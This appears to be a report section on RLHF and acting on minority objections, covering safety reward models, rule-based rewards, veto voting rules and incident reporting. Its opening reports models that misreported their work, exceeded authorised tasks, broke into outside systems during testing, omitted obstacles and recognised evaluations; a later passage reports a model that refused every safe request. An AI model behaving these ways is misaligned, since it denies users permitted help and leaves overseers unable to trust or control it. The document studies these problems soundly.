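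There is less evidence on sycophancy itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model of September 2026, has short chapters on health and hallucination and a long one on alignment, but none of their sections is named after sycophancy. The mental-health tests, which use simulated users, may cover some sycophantic behaviour.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that a model's behaviour can now block its release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found it more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't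 quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which it does not name.

These were systematic tests, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats an objection from a few people. A test of this kind gives every model the same tasks and produces a rate that developers can compare across versions, so a bad result is much harder to dismiss than a remark that a model feels slightly off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one such test, which checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. It is not publicly known whether this test influenced the decision about GPT-6.1.

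The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 therefore fits OpenAI's promise to block releases over behaviour, but it does not test the harder part of that promise, which is to block an update that has good results everywhere except in the opinion of a few testers. OpenAI may have held back such updates since 2025, but the public would probably never hear of it. OpenAI also had another possible reason to shelve GPT-6.1. Earlier that year, its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and other outside systems during testing, so the company was already under pressure over models that exceeded their authority.

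OpenAI planned to find the root cause and then use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It kept the same base model for later versions. The problem that stopped the release was thus meant to become a specific target of the next model's reward.

OpenAI released the next version on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems before the release and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception". According to passages from the card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, the two new models were about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations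 but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, so a decline in honest reporting does not automatically stop a release. OpenAI may have judged the decline small enough to accept, but without published results for GPT-6.1, outsiders can't compare the two versions. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when tested, good results are less reassuring, and OpenAI has more reason to listen to people who notice something odd in ordinary use.

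## Acting on an objection outside the reward model

OpenAI could have delayed the GPT-4o update in response to its testers' unease, regardless of what the reward model had learned. Such a delay would have used a separate channel, a route by which an objection can change training or release without being averaged into the reward score. Proposals range from a second score for safety to a person who can stop a release after reading a single report.

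### Why one report could be enough

The argument for a separate channel has four steps:

1. A comparison records which response a rater prefers, but not how much harm she expects from the other one.
2. A serious report contains reasons, and a vote discards them.
3. If the reasons turn out to be correct, one report can justify a change, however few people made it.
4. Developers should therefore investigate serious reports instead of averaging them.

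The claim about comparisons is well supported, but it supports asking raters better questions, such as Whitfill and Slocum's question about willingness to pay, as much as it supports a separate channel for objections. However, nobody can check the price a rater gives, whereas a reviewer can look up a claim that two named medicines interact dangerously.

Raters can't always explain their objections, so the investigator sometimes has to find the reason. The testers of GPT-4o could say only that something felt off, and a channel that required a full explanation would have excluded their objection.

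A single verified report can be enough to justify action, because few raters may notice a danger that threatens many users. Only 2 per cent of the raters in the medicine example noticed the interaction, but it threatens every user who takes both medicines. This reasoning is weaker for objections based on values. A reviewer can establish that members of a small religious community read a joke as incitement, but cannot use a reference book to settle whether an assistant should tell it.

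After verifying a danger, the reviewer still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose the danger arises in one conversation in ten million, and the only available fix makes the model refuse 1 per cent of all medical questions. The fix may well do more harm than the danger. To find out, the reviewer has to estimate how often each problem occurs.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, make a stronger case for counting reports. They argue that one person's bad experience need not imply a problem with the whole system, and propose that developers or outside bodies collect reports from the public and act on patterns. One rejected loan application doesn't show that a bank's algorithm discriminates, but many similar rejections might. The same goes for flattery, since any one warm reply could be harmless. However, they accept that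 some problems are not statistical. An answer that omits a lethal interaction is defective by itself, and a reviewer can see that without a second report. The argument for investigation is therefore strongest for claims that someone can check against a single response.

### Separate scores for safety

The smallest step away from a single reward score is to use two. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023, training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Separating the objectives can help a good deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues' harmlessness-only model made far fewer errors on jailbreak prompts than their distributional models did. But someone then has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

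Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, criticise methods like Meta's for requiring developers to adjust this trade-off by hand. They set a limit on harm instead. Their raters first label each response safe or unsafe, considering 14 categories of harm, and then rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The safety judgements train a cost model C, with the loss

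loss = −log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ × C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ × C(y₂))

where y₁ is the response that the rater ranked as more harmful, y₂ is the other, and each s is +1 if she labelled that response unsafe and −1 if she labelled it safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to harm. The other two push the cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones, so zero has a meaning that it lacks on an ordinary reward scale.

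Ideally, training would maximise reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the researchers limit the average instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the limit is. In practice, they train the policy to maximise the average reward minus λ times the left side of the constraint. The multiplier λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy meets it.

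They applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and searched for new dangerous prompts between rounds. On their test prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. In a separate comparison, none of seven fixed weights between reward and cost did as well as the adjustable multiplier. Raters also agreed more often when asked about helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, but 61.7 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

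These are large improvements, but the starting model gave harmful answers about half the time. The crowdworkers also labelled both the training and test data, so a danger they could not recognise would have counted as safe in both.

Suppose that in the medicine example, 980 raters label answer A safe and 20 label it unsafe. If these labels alone determined A's cost, it would be −3.89, which is the earlier reward gap with its sign reversed and well within the limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues note that their cost model still follows the Bradley-Terry formula. A cost model scores safety separately but still pools the raters' judgements, so the 20 raters are outvoted again.

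Limiting the average creates a further problem. Suppose the cost model works perfectly and assigns a cost of −2 to 99 per cent of responses and +100 to the rest. The average is

0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × 100 = −0.98

which satisfies the limit when d is zero, although one response in a hundred is extremely dangerous.

Later methods tighten the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will satisfy its constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one successor replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs. A constraint on the distribution could catch the responses that cost 100, but it would not help with answer A if the cost model had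 learned from pooled labels that A's cost is −3.89.

### Rules and written specifications

A written rule can count without any votes. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI's researchers added rules to the reward directly. They broke a policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgemental towards the user". A language model acting as grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is then

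total = reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability) over the statements

To fit the weights, the researchers generated responses that followed the policy to different degrees, with the policy itself determining which should rank higher. For each pair, the loss is

max(0, 1 + total(worse) − total(better))

and it reaches zero only when the better response leads by at least 1.

A developer could use this method to reverse the result in the medicine example. Suppose the reward model scores A above B by 3.89, and a new rule requires the answer to warn about the interaction. If the grader always judges correctly whether an answer includes the warning, giving the rule a weight of 4.89 puts B ahead by 1. The 980 votes still affect the reward model's score, but not which answer satisfies the rule.

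Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large model. One learned only from comparisons about helpfulness. Another also learned from human comparisons about safety, and the third used the rules. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
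| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-trained model had the best balance, but the model trained on human safety comparisons was the safest. On 790 unsafe prompts from real users, OpenAI's moderation model flagged about 4 per cent of the first model's responses and 1 per cent of the second's. Which model is better depends on how much harm the extra flagged responses would do, but the combined score weights the two rates equally, regardless of severity.

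After the same study's first attempt at training on human safety comparisons, the model refused every safe request in the evaluation set, even though those comparisons made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's data. Raters had seen too few unnecessary refusals to mark down, so the model learned that refusing was nearly always fine. This suggests that a minority of records can strongly affect behaviour when few other records on the same kind of prompt oppose them. The 20 objections in the medicine example don't have this effect because 980 records contradict them on the same question.

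Rules have the opposite weakness, since they cover only what someone has already thought of. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant people have agreed in advance on a content policy, which defines unsafe requests, and a behaviour policy, which defines the right responses. Someone would have to add the pharmacist's warning at that stage. Long documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude have the same weakness with unforeseen dangers, because a general instruction to avoid harm doesn't include the fact that two particular drugs interact.

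The grader also has to know enough to apply the rule. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 93.6 per cent of the time and the smallest 43.8 per cent, though most of the statements were about easily visible features, such as an apology. "Mentions every dangerous interaction" would be much harder to judge than "warns against combining these two medicines". Specific reports help partly because a developer can turn them into specific rules.

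How developers use a specification determines whether its rules are pooled with other preferences. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier method, a language model compares responses using written principles, and those comparisons train the reward model, so a principle affects the policy only through the comparisons it produces. Mu and colleagues criticise one such principle, "choose the response that is less harmful", for leaving too much to the AI's discretion. They also argue that converting detailed instructions into comparisons can lose information, as happened with their model that refused everything. Applying the rule directly during reinforcement learning avoids this conversion.

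### A veto for a cohesive minority

Checking facts doesn't settle disputes about values, so some researchers have looked for voting rules that protect minorities better than averaging does. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) propose the disapproval veto core. Each person ranks the available options and marks those she finds unacceptable. A group that makes up a share s of the voters can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and every member prefers more than a share 1 − s of all the options to it. The options that no group can block form the core, and a separate process chooses among them.

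A group can therefore exclude a share of the options roughly proportional to its size. A 2 per cent group can block an option only if all its members prefer more than 98 per cent of the options to it. Even the worst of m options has only m − 1 others above it, so the group needs

(m − 1) / m > 0.98

which means m must be greater than 50. A developer who samples four responses to a prompt gives the 20 objectors no veto at all.

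Dong and colleagues also propose an approval-weighted version, which compares the group's size with the number of people who approve of the option. This gives small groups slightly more power. The table shows the share of voters a group must exceed to block its worst option, if everyone outside the group approves of that option.

| Number of options | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted version |
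|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 1.96% |

With three options, the first threshold is one third. Answer C, the friendly one with the warning, needed the same share of objectors to win under Borda. With 50 options, a 2 per cent group can block its worst option under the approval-weighted rule but falls just short under the standard rule.

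Generating more responses doesn't reliably help, because language models produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 responses and 100 of them omit the warning. If the objectors consider all 100 equally dangerous, they prefer only 90 per cent of the pool to each one, which isn't enough to block any of them. If the objectors all rank the 100 in the same order, from bad to worst, they can block the worst 19, but the other 81 remain.

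The veto is more useful for larger minorities. Dong and colleagues applied it to 319 sets of four AI responses to ethical prompts. People had ranked the responses and sometimes flagged them as unacceptable. In 50 of these sets, a rule that accepted any response with majority approval let through at least one response that a group could have blocked under the disapproval veto core. Each blocking group had to include more than a quarter of the raters.

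These rules don't account for how severe an objection is. A group large enough to veto a dangerous answer could also veto a harmless one whose tone it found unacceptable. The researchers assume that voters report their views truthfully, and leave incentives to exaggerate for later work. A developer could give pharmacists a third of the seats on a panel for medical questions, but would then have decided whose objections count before anyone voted.

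### Investigating individual reports

A human reviewer can use the reasons in a report directly. For example, a reviewer who reads the pharmacist's note, looks up the two medicines and confirms the danger could then correct the training data, add a rule or block the release.

Correcting the data works only if she corrects enough of it. Reversing one of the 980 records that favour A changes the balance to 979 to 21 and lowers the reward gap only from 3.89 to 3.84. She would have to relabel every comparison that involves the same omission, or replace those comparisons with new ones. A rule takes effect more directly, and a test made from the report can check every later version of the model. Blocking the release protects users while the developer works out what to change.

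People who work in drug safety have long experience with single reports. The United States runs the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to collect reports of possible side effects after vaccination. Each report describes a particular patient's reaction and the vaccine she received. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses VAERS as a precedent and calls adverse event reporting for AI a critical first step towards using data to judge regulation.

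VAERS offers only partial support for acting on one report, however. Dai, Raji and colleagues explain that it is used to find reactions that occur more often than usual, so a single report does not normally trigger action. They describe how doctors treating individual patients first noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was mainly to younger men.

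Vaccine investigators need the counts because myocarditis also occurs in unvaccinated people, so one case rarely proves the cause. An AI developer's task is easier in this respect, because the developer can read the dangerous answer, look up the interaction in a drug reference, and run the same prompt a thousand times to see how often the omission recurs.

In other respects, harm is easier to detect through reports in medicine. A patient with chest pain knows something is wrong, while a user who receives a friendly answer without a warning may not find out until she is ill and may never connect the illness to the chatbot. A vaccine also stays much the same for years, but a developer may replace a model before enough reports accumulate to reveal a pattern. Early reports from experts are therefore more valuable for AI than for vaccines.

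### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Outside reporting of AI flaws is still poorly organised. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many AI researchers didn't know where to report a flaw, and that only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Forms had from 7 to 53 fields, but most systems asked only for the model's name, while developers also need its version, how the user reached it and where the user was.

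Longpre and colleagues built a form for reporting flaws, with six required fields and up to 30 in total. The reporter first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it maliciously, then sees only the relevant questions. The reporter can send the result to several developers and databases at once. This matters for the medicine example because several companies' models might omit the same warning, and they found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

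The law covers a narrower set of events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in several jurisdictions. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within 10 days if they involve a death and 2 days if they cause serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

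The EU definition mainly covers harm that has already happened. California's includes some earlier warning signs, but these involve a model deceiving its developer in ways that increase catastrophic risk. A rater who spots a missing drug warning before release has found a near miss, which neither definition would ordinarily cover. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted equivalent of aviation's near-miss reporting.

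Automated monitoring is unlikely to fill the gap alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Those incidents need not have involved harmful answers, so the figure is weak evidence of how often monitors would miss a drug interaction. But it shows that even companies with extensive monitoring depend on people to notice many failures.

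A developer could hear raters' objections much earlier if the rating form had a checkbox for responses that might seriously hurt someone and a line for the reason. OpenAI's InstructGPT form had a similar question, but OpenAI apparently didn't use the answers to train the reward model.

### How much work the flags would create

An invented example gives a sense of the cost. Suppose raters judge 1,000,000 comparisons, of which 1,000 hide a serious danger. They flag 80 per cent of the dangerous ones and 1 per cent of the rest:

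0.80 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 999,000 = 800 + 9,990 = 10,790 flags

Only 7.4 per cent of these flags are correct. Checking them at ten minutes each takes about 1,800 hours, roughly one person's working year, and would cost $180,000 if a specialist's time costs $100 an hour. The comparisons themselves would cost $1 million at Lambert's lowest price of $1 each, so a large developer could afford to check every flag.

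The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them.

| Assumption changed | Flags | Correct | Hours of checking | Hours per danger found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,790 | 7.4% | 1,798 | 2.2 |
| Only 100 comparisons are dangerous | 10,079 | 0.8% | 1,680 | 21 |
| Raters wrongly flag 0.1% | 1,799 | 44.5% | 300 | 0.4 |
| Raters wrongly flag 5% | 50,750 | 1.6% | 8,458 | 10.6 |
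| Raters flag 2% of the dangers | 10,010 | 0.2% | 1,668 | 83 |

The last row is closest to the medicine example. If one rater judges each comparison and only 2 per cent of raters can recognise the danger, flags will catch about 20 of the 1,000 dangerous comparisons. The assumption of 80 per cent would hold only if most raters could see the danger or if medical questions were sent to people with medical knowledge.

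Even 20 correct flags could be worth the effort, because a reviewer who confirms one danger can search for others like it. Suppose the 1,000 dangerous comparisons involve 50 different dangers, with 20 comparisons for each. The chance that at least one of the 20 reaches a rater who recognises the danger is

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

so the flags would reveal about 17 of the 50 dangers. If the reviewers then found every similar comparison, they could correct about 330 records instead of 20. A vote doesn't have this advantage, since the pharmacist's choice on one pair leaves the lay readers' choices on the other 19 untouched.

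Ten minutes may be enough to look up a known interaction, but investigating an unfamiliar danger could take days. Duplicates, however, would reduce the work. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) examined twelve database entries for 2025 about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The entries included safety tests and articles that combined several stories. Removing the combined accounts and the duplicates left three individual cases.

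An AI system could screen the flags first. If it forwarded 90 per cent of the correct flags and 20 per cent of the false ones, reviewers would have 2,718 flags to check, which would take 453 hours. But it would also discard 80 correct flags. These would probably include the ones that depend on knowledge the AI lacks, so a developer should at least check a random sample of the rejected flags.

### False reports, needless refusals and the power of reviewers

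When a single report can trigger a response, people have an incentive to exaggerate. Investigating reports weakens that incentive because the reviewer, not the reporter, judges how serious the harm is. For example, a reviewer who reads a sentence reported as lethal can see that it is only clumsy.

Coordinated campaigns would mostly waste reviewers' time. A reviewer can group 10,000 reports of the same false claim and check it once, but checking 10,000 different false claims takes almost 1,700 hours, as long as checking all the false flags in the triage example. A developer could give priority to people whose earlier reports proved correct, but this conflicts with anonymity, which some reporters may need. It would also put a pharmacist making her first report at the back of the queue. Longpre and colleagues warn of further risks, including attackers who look for unrepaired flaws in a central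 store of reports, and their system doesn't store reports by default.

Over-refusal is harder to prevent. Each confirmed danger creates pressure for a new restriction, and people who are wrongly refused may not bother to complain. Mu and colleagues' model trained on human safety comparisons shows how serious over-refusal can be. A fix should address only the confirmed danger. In the medicine example, it is enough to add the warning, as answer C does, without refusing questions about medicines. It would also help to accept reports of needless refusals through the same channel, and to test each new rule on harmless requests before adopting it.

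Investigation also gives reviewers considerable power. A reviewer can dismiss a warning as easily as a majority can outvote it, and with less chance that anyone will notice. Dong and colleagues require that people be able to identify the group responsible whenever their rule excludes an option. Reviewers could meet a similar standard by recording who decided each serious case and why, and by letting the person who raised the warning appeal to someone else.

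Who employs the reviewers also matters. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that a developer's own staff have the most information and can change the model, but may choose to ignore what the reports show. An outside body can apply public or legal pressure, but it sees little beyond the reports and cannot fix the model. For a drug warning, an outside pharmacist with access to the model could confirm the danger without seeing any training data. To learn whether the next version had fixed it, she would still need the developer to tell her, or enough access to test that version herself.
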